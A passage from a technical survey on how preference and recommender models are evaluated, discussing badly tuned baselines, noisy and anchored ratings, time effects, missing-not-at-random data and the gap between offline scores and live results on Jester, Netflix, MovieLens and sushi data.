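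Weak models are a bigger problem on Jester when more ratings are available. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* also tests neural networks that describe each joke with eight numbers and each person with four. With 50 known jokes, personalising raised their correlation by 0.056. Larger networks gained up to 0.073, and increasing their size further hardly helped. Collaborative filtering gained 0.10 from the same number of jokes, so the networks were missing differences between people that a simpler method could use.

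This is good evidence that Jester can distinguish between methods when each is given 50 of a person's ratings. With only four, it could barely separate a personalised model from an average. The results also depend on which pairs of jokes are tested. On pairs with almost equal average ratings, where the average is no better than guessing, a personalised network was right 54% of the time. A test that includes every pair mixes these difficult cases with others in which the more popular joke is usually the right answer.

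### Baselines that lose because they are badly tuned

A new method can appear better than a baseline, the known method it is compared with, because researchers ran the baseline badly. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, found that this had happened for years on MovieLens 10M, a version of MovieLens with ten million ratings. Papers from 2013 to 2017 reported steady progress on this dataset, with each new method beating matrix factorisation by a wide margin. Rendle and colleagues found the problem by rerunning matrix factorisation more carefully.

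| Method | RMSE in earlier papers | RMSE when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation fitted by gradient descent | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
| Bayesian matrix factorisation | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| Best of the newer methods | 0.7634 | Not rerun |

Gradient descent improves one set of numbers step by step, while the Bayesian version averages over many plausible sets. Both methods were old by then, but the Bayesian one narrowly beat the best newer method. Adding ideas from the Netflix Prize, such as taking into account when someone rated a film and which other films they had watched, lowered the error to 0.7485.

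The two earlier results for gradient descent came from essentially the same method, though papers had listed them under different names. They differ by 0.023, which is more than the 0.018 improvement from the earliest of the new methods to the best. A reader of those papers therefore couldn't have known whether a difference in scores came from a better idea or a better setup.

Netflix contestants had the same difficulty, but also a reason to overcome it. Rendle and colleagues list errors for plain matrix factorisation that range from about 0.94 on the probe set to 0.8985 on the quiz set. The quiz set was typically only about 0.007 easier, so versions of this one simple method differed by about 0.035, more than a third of the winners' improvement over Cinematch. Contestants kept refining the method because the prize rewarded a low error however they achieved it, whereas a researcher who improves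 an old baseline usually has no new method to publish.

The usual safeguards don't reveal a bad setup. One paper reported a standard deviation of just 0.0004 for Bayesian matrix factorisation, but this measures only how much the results vary when the same setup is repeated. Sharing the code lets others reproduce the same poor result. Even a search for good settings can fail if it leaves out the right range, or a detail such as shuffling the data or stopping the fitting early.

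Rendle and colleagues add that the newer methods might also improve with better tuning. Their reruns show that the published comparisons couldn't support the conclusion that the newer methods were better, but they don't prove that the old methods are best.

Near-ties between preference models call for the same caution. When Cherapanamjeri and colleagues reran sushi set A, the logit and the best-of-three probit each scored 0.01 lower, which left the gap at 0.02. That gap is therefore more believable than a difference of 0.01 elsewhere in the table. The researchers used matrix completion to model a population and then counted matching people, whereas a recommender would normally estimate a new person's numbers from her own ratings. The method's score of 0.61 on Jester therefore isn't a reliable estimate of what well-tuned matrix factorisation could achieve.

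### What a fair comparison should report

A fair comparison should show how accuracy changes with the number of judgments the model sees from each person, starting from zero. On Jester, testing the same people after the model has seen 0, 4, 20 and 50 of their ratings would separate a method's ability to learn what is popular from its ability to learn individual taste. Every comparison should also include a baseline, either the average opinion or a logit, calculated without the test subjects' own ratings so that they don't leak into it.

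Researchers should also report how they tuned every method, including the settings they tried and the time they spent. If a baseline has a well-established score, they can check their version against it before using it in a new test. Someone who plans to use matrix factorisation on Netflix comparisons could first run it on the contest's original split. If the RMSE on the quiz set were 0.93, there would be a problem with the setup, since others have reached 0.90 with the plain method.

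Judging a small difference between two methods requires an estimate of its uncertainty, based on their answers to the same questions. Suppose two methods give different answers on 10% of 1,000 questions, each about a different person. The standard error of the difference in their accuracies is about one percentage point, so a lead of two points is only about twice what chance would typically produce. With 10,000 people, the same lead would be more than six times what chance would typically produce. Thousands of questions about the same few people would provide much less certainty, because one person's answers are related.

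The measure should match the intended use. Pairwise accuracy is suitable if the system has to choose between two items. The logarithmic penalty is more informative if the system has to estimate how likely a person is to prefer one of them. For a sushi menu, researchers should report how many people in the test data would find their favourite on it, and how far down their rankings the others would have to go to find something on the menu.

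## Does a rating or a ranking record what a person prefers?

A test of preference learning treats each person's recorded answer as correct. But the person might answer differently next month, or a number on the screen might have influenced the answer. Researchers have studied both problems by asking people to rate the same films twice and by showing them misleading predicted ratings.

### Rating the same films twice

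*Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) describes a film recommender that worked by email. Its members rated films from 1 to 10. The researchers asked 100 early members to rate the same list again six weeks after their first ratings, and 22 replied. Three sent back ratings identical to their first ones, evidently copies, so the researchers discarded them. For the other 19, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.83.

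The correlation of 0.83 between two attempts limits how well any method can predict ratings. If each rating is a steady opinion plus a random fluctuation, steady opinions account for 83% of the variation in ratings. Someone who knew every steady opinion still couldn't predict the fluctuations, so her predictions would have a correlation of √0.83, or 0.91, with the ratings. Hill and colleagues' best method reached 0.62, and the ratings of two nationally known critics reached 0.22. A correlation of 0.62 accounts for 38% of the variation (0.62² ≈ 0.38), less than half of what was predictable in principle.

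The "magic barrier" is the lowest error that any recommender can be expected to reach. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* presents a user study that estimated it on a commercial film site. Hill and colleagues' result gives a rough value for Netflix. If Netflix ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.1 stars and are equally repeatable, their fluctuations have a standard deviation of 1.1 × √0.17, or about 0.45 stars, and no method could have an RMSE below that.

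The contest's winners had an error of 0.8567, nearly twice as much. Hill and colleagues' figure may be too high, since people who volunteer to rate hundreds of films again are probably more careful than most, and some may have remembered their first answers. But inconsistency alone could explain the winners' remaining error only if the correlation between repeated ratings were about 0.39, far below that figure. Feuerverger and colleagues may still be right that nobody could do much better than the winners on these data, but the main reason would then be that a person's ratings of other films contain too little information about her opinion of the film being predicted.

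Fluctuations of 0.45 stars would also put some pairs of films in the wrong order. If a woman's steady opinions of two films are one star apart, her ratings would reverse their order about 6% of the time, ignoring the rounding to whole stars. If her opinions are half a star apart, this rises to about 22%.

Asking people to rate the same items again can reduce the noise. In *Rate it again*, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) used repeated ratings to clean existing datasets and report very significant gains in accuracy. They considered it impractical to ask people to re-rate everything, so they also studied the gains from re-rating only some items. Based on Hill and colleagues' figures, steady opinions would account for 91% of the variation in the average of two ratings and 94% in the average of three.

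### When a prediction is on the screen

A person can give the same rating twice without it being accurate, because the same influence may be present both times. One such influence is the recommender's own prediction. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, studied how seeing a prediction affects people's film ratings. According to a press release, innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad*, people re-rated films in the first of three experiments. Their ratings tended to move towards the displayed prediction whether or not it was accurate. The researchers also found that people could detect manipulated predictions and rated fairly consistently across different rating scales.

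The effect also occurs when the experience is fresh. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, ran three laboratory experiments, two of them with television programmes that people rated immediately after watching. The displayed prediction acted as an anchor, pulling people's ratings towards it. The pull was linear, so a prediction twice as far off moved ratings about twice as much. It also depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was, which suggests that they treated the prediction as information about the programme.

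The linear result makes it easy to work out what anchoring does to a test. If k is the strength of the pull, then:

rating = (1 − k) × opinion + k × displayed prediction

Suppose a subscriber's own opinion of a film is 3 stars, the site predicts 4, and k is 0.3, so her rating moves 30% of the way toward the prediction. On a scale that allows fractions, she gives the film 3.3. The recorded error is 0.7 stars, 30% smaller than the true error of one star, because the prediction influenced her rating. A new method that makes similar mistakes also appears somewhat more accurate than it is.

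Hiding some of the ratings doesn't solve this, because the hidden ratings have the same distortion as the visible ones. The distortion can also accumulate. In a later paper, *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius and colleagues point out that distorted ratings become new inputs to the recommender and make its estimates of what people like inaccurate.

Netflix collected its ratings inside a working recommender, so the predictions subscribers saw may have anchored their ratings. The released files don't show what those predictions were, so nobody can measure the effect from them. Feuerverger and colleagues note that subscribers could also rate a film they had rented but not watched. Someone who hasn't seen a film has little to go on except its reputation and any prediction on the screen. The risk seems smaller for Jester, where people read each joke before rating it, and the sushi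 survey had no recommender.

### Why did Netflix ratings rise in 2004?

In early 2004, the average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Yehuda Koren, a member of the team that won the Netflix Prize, investigated the cause. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, considers three explanations:

- Netflix had become better at matching people with films they would like.
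- People had begun to give higher ratings in general, perhaps because Netflix had changed the labels on the stars.
- New customers were less demanding than the early ones.

Koren rejects the third explanation because customers who had been rating films since before 2003 also gave higher ratings after the jump. To compare the other two, he used a model that splits each predicted rating into a baseline and a match. The baseline combines the overall average, how highly the film is usually rated and how generously the subscriber usually rates. The match measures how well the film suits that subscriber's taste. If the average is 3.6, the film adds 0.4, the subscriber is 0.2 stricter than most and the match adds 0.3, the predicted rating is 4.1 stars.

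The match improved steadily from early 2004, as the first explanation predicts, while the baseline jumped once, at about the time the raw ratings changed. Better matching therefore explains some of the increase, but something else seems to have made people rate films more generously. Koren hypothesizes that five stars once meant "superb movie" and later meant "loved it". Feuerverger and colleagues also say that the cause is unknown.

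Four stars in 2003 may therefore mean something different from four stars in 2005, even from a subscriber whose taste hasn't changed. The better match doesn't show that tastes changed either, since people could have been renting films that suited them better.

Ratings also rise with a film's age. To keep the 2004 jump from distorting the result, Koren looked at the roughly 44 million ratings of films that had been in the dataset for at least 1,500 days. The match between viewers and films kept improving as these films grew older, while the baseline didn't rise. He concludes that people probably choose old films more carefully than new ones. If so, an older film's higher average partly reflects who chose to watch it.

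### Generous days and changed tastes

A subscriber's ratings also vary from day to day. Koren found that the ratings a subscriber gives on one day tend to cluster around a single value. The subscriber may be in a good mood, the first rating may influence the next, or someone else in the household may be using the account.

To see which changes matter most, he added them one at a time to a model that uses only baselines and ignores personal taste. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it.

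| What may change over time | RMSE on quiz set |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9799 |
| Each film's general standing | 0.9771 |
| Gradual drift in each subscriber's generosity | 0.9731 |
| Shifts in generosity that last one day | 0.9605 |
| How strongly each subscriber's ratings reflect a film's standing | 0.9555 |

Modeling one-day shifts reduced the error by 0.0126, about three times as much as modeling gradual drift. The final model comes close to Cinematch's RMSE of 0.9514 without modeling whether a subscriber prefers comedies or thrillers. A good RMSE on Netflix can therefore come largely from predicting how people use the star scale.

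A live service may not be able to get some of this gain. If a subscriber rated six films on one evening and the test hides two of the ratings, the other four show whether she was being generous. A recommender that has to suggest a film before she rates anything that evening doesn't have this information.

Koren's full model also lets each subscriber's tastes change. With 200 numbers for each person and each film, adding all the time effects lowered the RMSE from 0.8911 to 0.8799. This improvement reflects changes in both people's tastes and how generously they rate, so it doesn't show how much their tastes changed. Koren also tried giving less weight to older ratings, but predictions were best when he didn't reduce their weight, which suggests that old preferences remain useful. That doesn't prove that people's tastes are stable, because old ratings also help a model learn which films appeal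 to the same people.

The split between baseline and match doesn't perfectly separate how a person uses the scale from how much they enjoy films either. Someone's ratings will rise across the board if they start to enjoy films more in general or if they enjoy them as much as before but rate more generously, and the ratings alone don't distinguish the two.

One-day shifts are a particular problem when researchers turn ratings into comparisons. Suppose a woman slightly prefers one film to another, but gives it 3 stars on a bad day and gives the other 4 stars on a good day. Treating the higher rating as the preference puts the wrong film first. Comparing only films rated on the same day would avoid this, but it would discard most of the pairs. The average subscriber rated 209 films on about 40 days. If those ratings were spread evenly, only about 2% of the subscriber's pairs would fall on the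 same day.

### Scoring and ranking the same sushi

In the sushi survey, unlike in Jester and Netflix, the same people gave both scores and rankings. When the two disagree, it can't be because two groups of people had different tastes.

Suppose a respondent ranks salmon first, then scallop, mackerel and octopus, and scores them 4, 4, 2 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. Four of the six pairs have the same order in the ranking and the scores. Salmon and scallop have equal scores, which doesn't contradict the ranking because the scale is too coarse to record a small preference. The scores for mackerel and octopus do contradict the ranking. She may have changed her mind between the two tasks or made a mistake in one of them, and her answers don't show which order is right. A measure of agreement should therefore report ties and contradictions separately.

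The ties can also help show whether the ranking holds information that the scores don't. If respondents ordered equally scored items arbitrarily, nobody could predict those orders better than chance. So if a model trained on other people's answers predicts 60% of those orders correctly, the rankings record differences that the scores are too coarse to show.

*Nantonac collaborative filtering* (2010), a follow-up to Kamishima's 2003 paper of the same main title, describes a way to convert rankings into scores. The method assumes a distribution for how much a person likes different items, then scores each position in the ranking by the value expected there. These expected values come from order statistics, the theory of how the largest, second-largest and later values in a random sample behave.

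The estimated gaps between ranked items depend on the assumed distribution of liking. If liking is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected values for ten items are equally spaced, at 10/11, 9/11 and so on down to 1/11. If liking follows a bell curve, the top items are further apart than the middle ones. The expected values for the first two items are 1.54 and 1.00 standard deviations above the average, a difference of 0.54, while the fifth and sixth differ by only 0.25. A ranking alone can't show which distribution fits a particular diner.

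The same theory helps when someone ranks only part of a list. If ten items are a random sample of 100, her favourite of the ten has an expected position of 101/11, or about ninth, in her full ranking. A simple conversion that treated it as her favourite of all 100 would overstate how much she likes it.

The 2010 paper reports that this conversion made ranked recommendations more accurate with memory-based methods, which compare a person directly with others in the data. This suggests that rankings can be a better input than scores for producing a ranked list. It is weaker evidence that rankings are closer to what people prefer, because a test that asks for a ranking favors a method trained on rankings. A more neutral test would use both formats to predict something else, such as what the same people order in a restaurant, but the survey didn't collect that information.

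### Answers that the forms don't allow

A full ranking can't contain a cycle. Someone choosing from one pair at a time might prefer tuna to squid, squid to egg, and egg to tuna, perhaps because she pays attention to different things in each pair. If she has to rank all three, she must reverse at least one of those choices. Ten kinds of sushi contain 120 sets of three. A person who tossed a coin for every pair would produce cycles in about 30 of them, but if she ranked the ten kinds at random she would produce none. The lack of cycles in the sushi rankings therefore isn't evidence that diners are consistent, and the data can't be used to test a theory of why one person's choices might form a cycle.

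People could not answer "none of these" in any of the three datasets. Hill and colleagues' email form came closer by letting members mark a film they hadn't seen as "must-see" or "not-interested". Members did this about 2,100 times and gave 55,000 ordinary ratings. These marks record whether people wanted to watch a film, which can differ from how highly they rate it afterwards.

The sushi scores record strength of preference, which the rankings leave out. Two diners may rank four kinds of sushi in the same order while one scores them 4, 4, 4 and 3 and the other 4, 1, 0 and 0. A model fitted only to the rankings would treat these diners the same, but if a restaurant ran out of their favourite, the first would barely be disappointed and the second might not come back.

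### What averaging can repair

Individual answers don't need to be accurate if their errors are random and independent, because models combine so many answers. The average film in the Netflix training data has about 5,650 ratings. If each includes a random fluctuation of 0.45 stars, the fluctuations shift the film's average by only about 0.006 stars. A subscriber's 19 ratings give a less precise estimate of how generously she rates, with an error of about 0.1 stars from fluctuations alone, but that is still much smaller than the error in a single rating.

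Large test sets also make comparisons between methods less sensitive to random fluctuations in ratings. The winners' lead of 0.0958 over Cinematch is far too large for such fluctuations in 1.4 million test ratings to explain, but their lead of 0.00001 over the runner-up could be due to chance. If the two teams' predictions typically differed by 0.05 stars, asking subscribers to rate the same films again would change the gap by about 0.00002 by chance, enough to reverse the order.

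Averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. If a new label on the stars adds 0.2 to every rating, the average of a million ratings is 0.2 too high. A model can correct for a shared error only if the data show when or where it occurred. Koren could estimate the 2004 jump and the one-day shifts because Netflix published the date of each rating, but he couldn't separate members of a household because the files don't record who was using the account.

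A service could correct for anchoring in the same way if it recorded the prediction each person saw. In the earlier example, a rating of 3.3 with a displayed prediction of 4 and a pull of 0.3 gives an opinion of (3.3 − 1.2) / 0.7, or 3 stars. The service could estimate the pull by showing some randomly chosen people no prediction, or a slightly altered one. Netflix's public files don't include the predictions or data from such an experiment.

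Researchers have also tried to find unreliable ratings without asking people to rate items again. Said and Bellogín (2018) study how coherent people's ratings are, and report improvements on two public datasets that lack the information needed to calculate the magic barrier. *Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems* objects that work on noisy ratings concentrates on accuracy measured on recorded data, although a recommender is meant to give people a good personal experience.

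Accuracy can be especially misleading if researchers also clean the test set. Suppose a man dislikes nearly every musical but gives one five stars. That rating may be a mistake, or it may be the most useful one he has given. Deleting it from the test set would raise the score of any method that predicts he dislikes all musicals. Researchers who clean their training data should therefore leave the test ratings unchanged, unless they can ask the same people to rate the items again.

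## Whose preferences, and about which items, are missing?

The datasets would cover only certain people and certain items even if every recorded answer were accurate. Jester's users are people who found a joke website, the sushi respondents answered a commercial online survey in Japan, and Netflix seems to have picked subscribers who had rated about 20 films or more. Researchers often narrow these samples further. Most people in the Jester and Netflix data also judged only some of the items.

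### Which groups can researchers compare?

Jester's and Netflix's files contain no personal details, so researchers cannot use them to check whether a method predicts women's ratings as accurately as men's, or whether opinions differ between age groups. They can only compare people by how they rated, such as those who rated 20 films with those who rated 500. *SimBench* preferred datasets with rich personal details but included Jester because it added variety to the tasks. Adding personal details would allow more comparisons but make people easier to identify, which was the objection to Netflix's second contest.

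The sushi survey recorded gender, age and region, but some groups are tiny. Laha, Dutta and Roy (2017), in *A novel sandwich algorithm for empirical Bayes analysis of rank data*, divided the 5,000 respondents into 24 groups by gender, age band, and eastern or western Japan. Only 12 respondents were women aged 60 or over in the east, and only five were women of that age in the west. These 17 women were about one respondent in 300, far below older women's share of Japan's population.

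The regional difference that Laha and colleagues found among women could come entirely from those five respondents. They estimated each group's shared ranking of four kinds of sushi. The probability that fatty tuna came top was 44% for the five western women and between 66% and 69% for the other 23 groups. They then calculated the probability that fatty tuna came top in all six age bands at once, which differed between eastern and western women but not between eastern and western men. That probability can't exceed the probability for any one age band, so the five women's result limits it to 44% for western women.

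Comparisons between larger groups are more reliable. *Angle-Based Models for Ranking Data* (2017) compared 3,285 respondents from eastern Japan with 1,715 from the west. People in the east liked salmon roe and tuna more, while people in the west liked squid, shrimp and sea eel more. These differences are consistent with the large overlap between the regions in *Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions*, which compared whole rankings rather than individual kinds of sushi. The second study counted 3,448 people as eastern, probably because one study used where respondents grew up and the other used where they lived at the time.

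Even a few hundred people may be too few to rank the middle items. *Clustered Mallows Model* (2024) separates respondents by where they lived longest before age 15 and looks at 280 of them. They clearly like fatty tuna most and cucumber roll least, but they split 54% to 46% between tuna and shrimp. The standard error is about three percentage points, so the two could easily be equally popular.

| Dataset | Personal details | A question it can help answer | A question it can't answer |
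|---|---|---|---|
| Jester | None | Are people with unusual ratings harder to predict? | Do younger people find different jokes funny? |
| Sushi | Gender, age band, region | Did eastern respondents like salmon roe more than western ones? | Do women over 60 in western Japan like fatty tuna less than other women do? |
| Netflix | None | Are people who rated few films harder to predict? | Does a method work equally well for men and women? |

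### Choosing people because they disagree

*From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues, 2024) used Jester to study whether a model predicts some people's preferences much better than others'. Of 73,421 users, it kept only those who had rated all 100 jokes. It then used principal component analysis to summarise each person's ratings and picked 1,000 people whose ratings were as different as possible.

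These choices make sense for testing a measure of inequality. If some people had rated fewer jokes, a model might predict their ratings badly just because it had less data about them. Spreading out the sample also ensures it includes unusual tastes.

But the 1,000 people are only 1.4% of Jester's users, and how they were chosen affects the result. The study's model uses a joke's text to predict one score for everyone, so its error for each person depends on how far their ratings are from that score. Choosing people with very different ratings will usually make the errors larger and more unequal.

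Suppose a model has an error of 0.2 for 90% of people and 0.8 for the other 10%. Its average error is 0.26, and the average error for the worst-predicted fifth of people is 2.5 times that for the best-predicted fifth. If a researcher samples equal numbers from the two groups, the same model has an average error of 0.50 and a ratio of 4.

In Gowaikar and colleagues' sample, this ratio was about 4.8 with two simple ways of rescaling people's ratings. Mehestan scaling, a more elaborate method, reduced it to 2.8 but more than tripled the average squared error. A model can therefore be much less accurate for some of these 1,000 people than for others. Estimating how unequal its errors would be across all Jester users would require a random sample of them, and an estimate for the public would also need people who had never visited the site.

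### Ratings that people don't give

Ratings are missing not at random if the chance that a rating is absent depends on what the rating would have been. This happens if people tend to avoid films they expect to dislike, or watch them but don't rate them.

Suppose a viewer would give 5 stars to two films and 2 stars to eight others. She has a 0.8 probability of rating each film she likes and a 0.1 probability of rating each film she dislikes. On average, she records 1.6 five-star ratings and 0.8 two-star ratings. Across many viewers like her, the recorded ratings average (1.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2) / 2.4 = 4.0 stars. Her true average for the ten films is (2 × 5 + 8 × 2) / 10 = 2.6 stars.

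Testing a method on recorded ratings hidden from it doesn't reveal the problem, because low ratings are equally scarce among the hidden ones. The test can even favour the worse of two methods. The table compares predicting 5 stars for every film with predicting 2 stars.

| Prediction for every film | RMSE on recorded ratings | RMSE on all ten films |
|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 1.73 | 2.68 |
| 2 stars | 2.45 | 1.34 |

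Predicting 5 stars scores better on the recorded ratings, even though it is wrong about eight of the ten films.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, found a similar reversal in a simulation based on MovieLens. They filled in the whole table of ratings so that they knew the right answers, then hid about 95% of the ratings, hiding low ones more often than high ones. Predictions that mistook many 1-star films for 5-star films had a true average error of 0.102 stars. Predictions that mistook the same number of 4-star films for 5-star films had a true average error of 0.026. But on the visible ratings, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions appeared much more accurate.

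Recorded ratings are still a suitable test of how well a model predicts people's ratings of films they choose to watch. The missing ratings matter when a service uses the model's predictions to recommend films from its whole catalogue, including ones a viewer would normally avoid.

### Comparing self-chosen songs with random ones

Researchers can measure this problem by asking people to rate items they didn't choose. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2006 study that did this with users of LaunchCast, a Yahoo online radio service that adapted to people's ratings. Each volunteer rated ten songs chosen at random from a list of 1,000, and could play a 30-second clip of each. The researchers compared these ratings with those people had given during normal use of the service. In total, 35,786 people took part, but most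 of the results cover 5,400 who already had at least ten ratings.

Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer for the random songs. People don't seem to have become stricter for the study. In about 1,700 cases, someone had rated the same song before and during the study, and the two ratings generally agreed well.

Nearly 65% of people surveyed said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 94% said that they very often rated songs they loved, 78% said so for songs they hated, and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Marlin and colleagues estimated that LaunchCast's data contained 22.5% of the five-star ratings that people would have given, but only 1.4% of the one-star ratings. The second figure is surprisingly low if people rate songs they hate as often as they said. This is probably because the survey asked about songs people had heard, while LaunchCast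 used their ratings to choose what to play, so they may rarely have heard songs they would have hated.

Marlin and colleagues then trained a model on self-chosen ratings and tested it on the random songs. When the model did not account for why ratings were missing, its average error was 1.21 stars. When the researchers gave it their estimates of how likely people were to record each rating, the error fell to 0.71. These estimates relied on random-song ratings from 400 other volunteers. The model did much worse when it adjusted the estimates itself, apparently because it treated almost all the missing ratings as two stars.

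Even the random songs weren't a sample of all music, because each already had at least 500 ratings. The listeners were also volunteers, who had to click on a link to join the study. Marlin and colleagues found that Netflix's data contain a much larger share of high ratings than their random sample of song ratings does. This is weak evidence that people mostly rate films they like, because people may just like the average film more than the average song.

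### Giving rare ratings more weight

The main correction, inverse-probability weighting, weights each recorded rating by the inverse of its chance of being recorded. In the earlier example, each five-star rating gets a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and each two-star rating gets 1 / 0.1 = 10. The 1.6 five-star ratings then count as two and the 0.8 two-star ratings count as eight, so the weighted average is the correct 2.6 stars.

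A researcher can correct a method's test score in the same way:

Estimated average error = (sum of error / chance of being recorded) / number of person–item pairs

The sum covers only the recorded ratings, but it is divided by the number of all pairs, including those without a rating. Schnabel and colleagues used these weights to train matrix factorisation as well as to test it. On randomly chosen songs in the Yahoo data, the weights reduced the RMSE from 1.38 to 0.99 stars. They also asked 290 people to shop for a coat in a simulated online shop, then rate some coats they had looked at and some random ones. The weights helped less with the random coats, lowering the RMSE from 1.10 to 1.05.

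The correction assumes that every rating has some chance of being recorded. If a viewer would never rate a horror film, there are no horror ratings from her to weight more heavily. It also assumes that researchers know these chances or can estimate them well. A service knows them if it chooses at random which items people rate, but researchers have to estimate them when people choose for themselves.

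Schnabel and colleagues used a small sample of ratings for randomly chosen songs to estimate how likely people were to rate each song in the Yahoo data. For the coats, they used details such as people's age and gender, and whether the shop had promoted a coat. Netflix's public data include neither random ratings nor such details. Even with more details, people may rate an item for unrecorded reasons, such as a friend's recommendation. *PUID* (2026) calls this hidden confounding and says it is widespread in real recommenders.

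Imperfect estimates of these probabilities can still help. If a researcher assumes that the viewer rates films she dislikes with a probability of 0.2, when the true value is 0.1, the weighted average is 3.0 stars. This is still closer to the true average of 2.6 than the unweighted 4.0. In Schnabel and colleagues' simulations, even poor estimates never made test scores less accurate than leaving out the weights. But very small probabilities make the results unstable, since a rating with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being recorded counts 1,000 times.

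Some methods depend less on accurate estimates of these chances. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024) describes "doubly robust" methods, which combine the weights with predictions of a model's errors on the missing ratings. The result is correct on average if either the chances or the predicted errors are accurate. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes another approach, in which researchers must choose a limit on how wrong they assume the estimated chances can be, then train a model for the worst case within that limit.

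### How little the recorded ratings prove

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) explains that recorded ratings alone generally can't show how people's opinions affect their chance of giving a rating. The ratings can only give a range for the true average. The low end assumes that every missing rating would be one star, and the high end assumes five stars.

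In the viewer example, people record 24% of their ratings, and these average 4.0 stars, so the true average could be anywhere from 1.72 to 4.76. Netflix's data contain 1.18% of the possible ratings, with an average of about 3.6 stars, so the true average could be between 1.03 and 4.98. Without further evidence or assumptions, we can infer almost nothing from the ratings about what subscribers would think of the average film in the catalogue.

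Chen and colleagues narrow such ranges by using other information about people who didn't leave a rating. In tests on customer-service conversations, they had language models assess each conversation, which narrowed the ranges by about 89%. Netflix's public data have no comparable record of what subscribers thought of films they didn't rate.

Sushi set A has no missing rankings because all 5,000 respondents ranked all ten kinds. Almost every Jester user also rated all the jokes in the gauge set. Averages of these judgments describe the participants' opinions without guessing missing answers, although people still chose whether to take part. Jester's software used the gauge ratings to decide which other jokes to recommend, so the missing ratings for those jokes depend partly on answers that researchers can see. This makes them easier to correct for than Netflix's missing ratings.

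The sushi survey's five-point scores are less complete. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) reports that scoring the ten kinds in set A was optional and that most respondents scored only a few. If so, people may have skipped kinds they had no strong opinion about. But PrefLib describes the scores as covering the hundred kinds in set B, of which each person ranked only ten. In that case, most scores for set A's kinds could be missing because those kinds weren't among the ten a person ranked.

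### Old jokes and films

Jester's first 100 jokes were online by March 1999, so they can't refer to anything later, and jokes about the news of the time may no longer make sense. When Goldberg and colleagues collected the first 40, they tried to avoid jokes that were highly offensive by the standards of the late 1990s. Some jokes may offend more people now, but the old ratings can't show how many, or how people would react to the jokes the researchers rejected. The site later stopped showing some jokes, but this doesn't prove that people found them offensive.

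The jokes' age matters little for testing whether a method can find people with similar tastes, because the ratings still record real differences between people. It matters more if a model has to predict what people find funny today. In a test like *SimBench*, which compares language models' predictions with recorded answers, a model that correctly predicted current opinions would lose points wherever opinions had changed.

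Netflix's ratings end in December 2005, so they can't be used to test how well a method predicts reactions to later films. Researchers often leave out less popular films too. In one test, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues included only films with at least 150,000 ratings, or ratings from about 31% of subscribers. A good score on that test is no evidence that a method can recommend obscure films.

### The missing salmon

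Sushi set A appears to leave out salmon. *Modeling Preferences* and *Clustered Mallows Model* list the same ten kinds, including salmon roe but not salmon, so the "Sake" (salmon) in one other paper's list is probably a mistake.

Salmon is now a major omission. In February 2026, the seafood company Umios surveyed 3,000 people in Japan aged 15 to 59 who ate at conveyor-belt sushi restaurants at least once a month. According to Nippon.com's *Salmon Leads Conveyor-Belt Sushi Ranking for Fifteenth Consecutive Year* (2026), 47.7% said they often chose salmon. Lean tuna came second, over 11 percentage points behind.

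This doesn't show that Kamishima's respondents would have ranked salmon first, or that tastes have changed since his survey. His respondents didn't have to be regular customers of conveyor-belt restaurants, and some were over 59. The questions also differed, since Kamishima asked people to rank sushi by preference and Umios asked what they often ate. Price affects the answer to Umios's question, because customers spent an average of 1,980 yen on 9.9 plates, too little to include much fatty tuna or sea urchin. When people who wanted to visit Hokkaido, an island known for its seafood, named the sushi they would like to eat there, salmon roe came first.

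Leaving out a popular item limits what researchers can learn from the others. The four types of taste in Shi's model, for example, describe preferences among only these ten kinds, so the model can't show whether salmon lovers form a group of their own. A restaurant also couldn't use set A to predict which dishes would lose customers if it added salmon. Even with a score for salmon, a logit model would predict that every other dish would lose the same percentage of its customers.

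## Do better scores lead to better results in a running service?

A low RMSE would only show that a method predicts ratings well, even if the Netflix data covered every subscriber and film. Netflix wanted its subscribers to find something to watch and to keep paying. Offline evaluation, or testing a method on recorded data without showing its output to anyone, can't directly measure whether they do. An A/B test can, because it randomly assigns users to different versions of a live service and compares what they do.

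### What Netflix kept from the contest

Netflix took its most useful results from the contest's first year. The winners of the 2007 Progress Prize spent more than 2,000 hours on a blend of 107 algorithms and gave Netflix the source code. Amatriain and Basilico (2012), in *Netflix Recommendations*, explain that the company picked out the two best algorithms, matrix factorisation (RMSE 0.8914) and a restricted Boltzmann machine (RMSE 0.8990), which is a simple neural network that learns patterns in people's ratings. A weighted combination of the two reduced the RMSE to 0.88, achieving about three quarters of the improvement over Cinematch that later won the $1 million.

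Both algorithms needed more work before Netflix could use them. The contestants had designed them for 100 million ratings, but Netflix had more than 5 billion. The algorithms also couldn't adapt as members added new ratings. Netflix solved these problems and put both algorithms into service. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reports that the company was still using algorithms from the contest to predict ratings.

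Netflix never adopted the final winning blend. Its engineers tested some of the new methods on recorded data and decided that the extra accuracy didn't seem worth the engineering effort. By then, the company was also less interested in predicting ratings. Neither reason implies that subscribers would have disliked the blend's recommendations. For the two algorithms that Netflix did adopt, the engineers report only RMSE in their accounts, with no live results.

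### From DVDs to streaming

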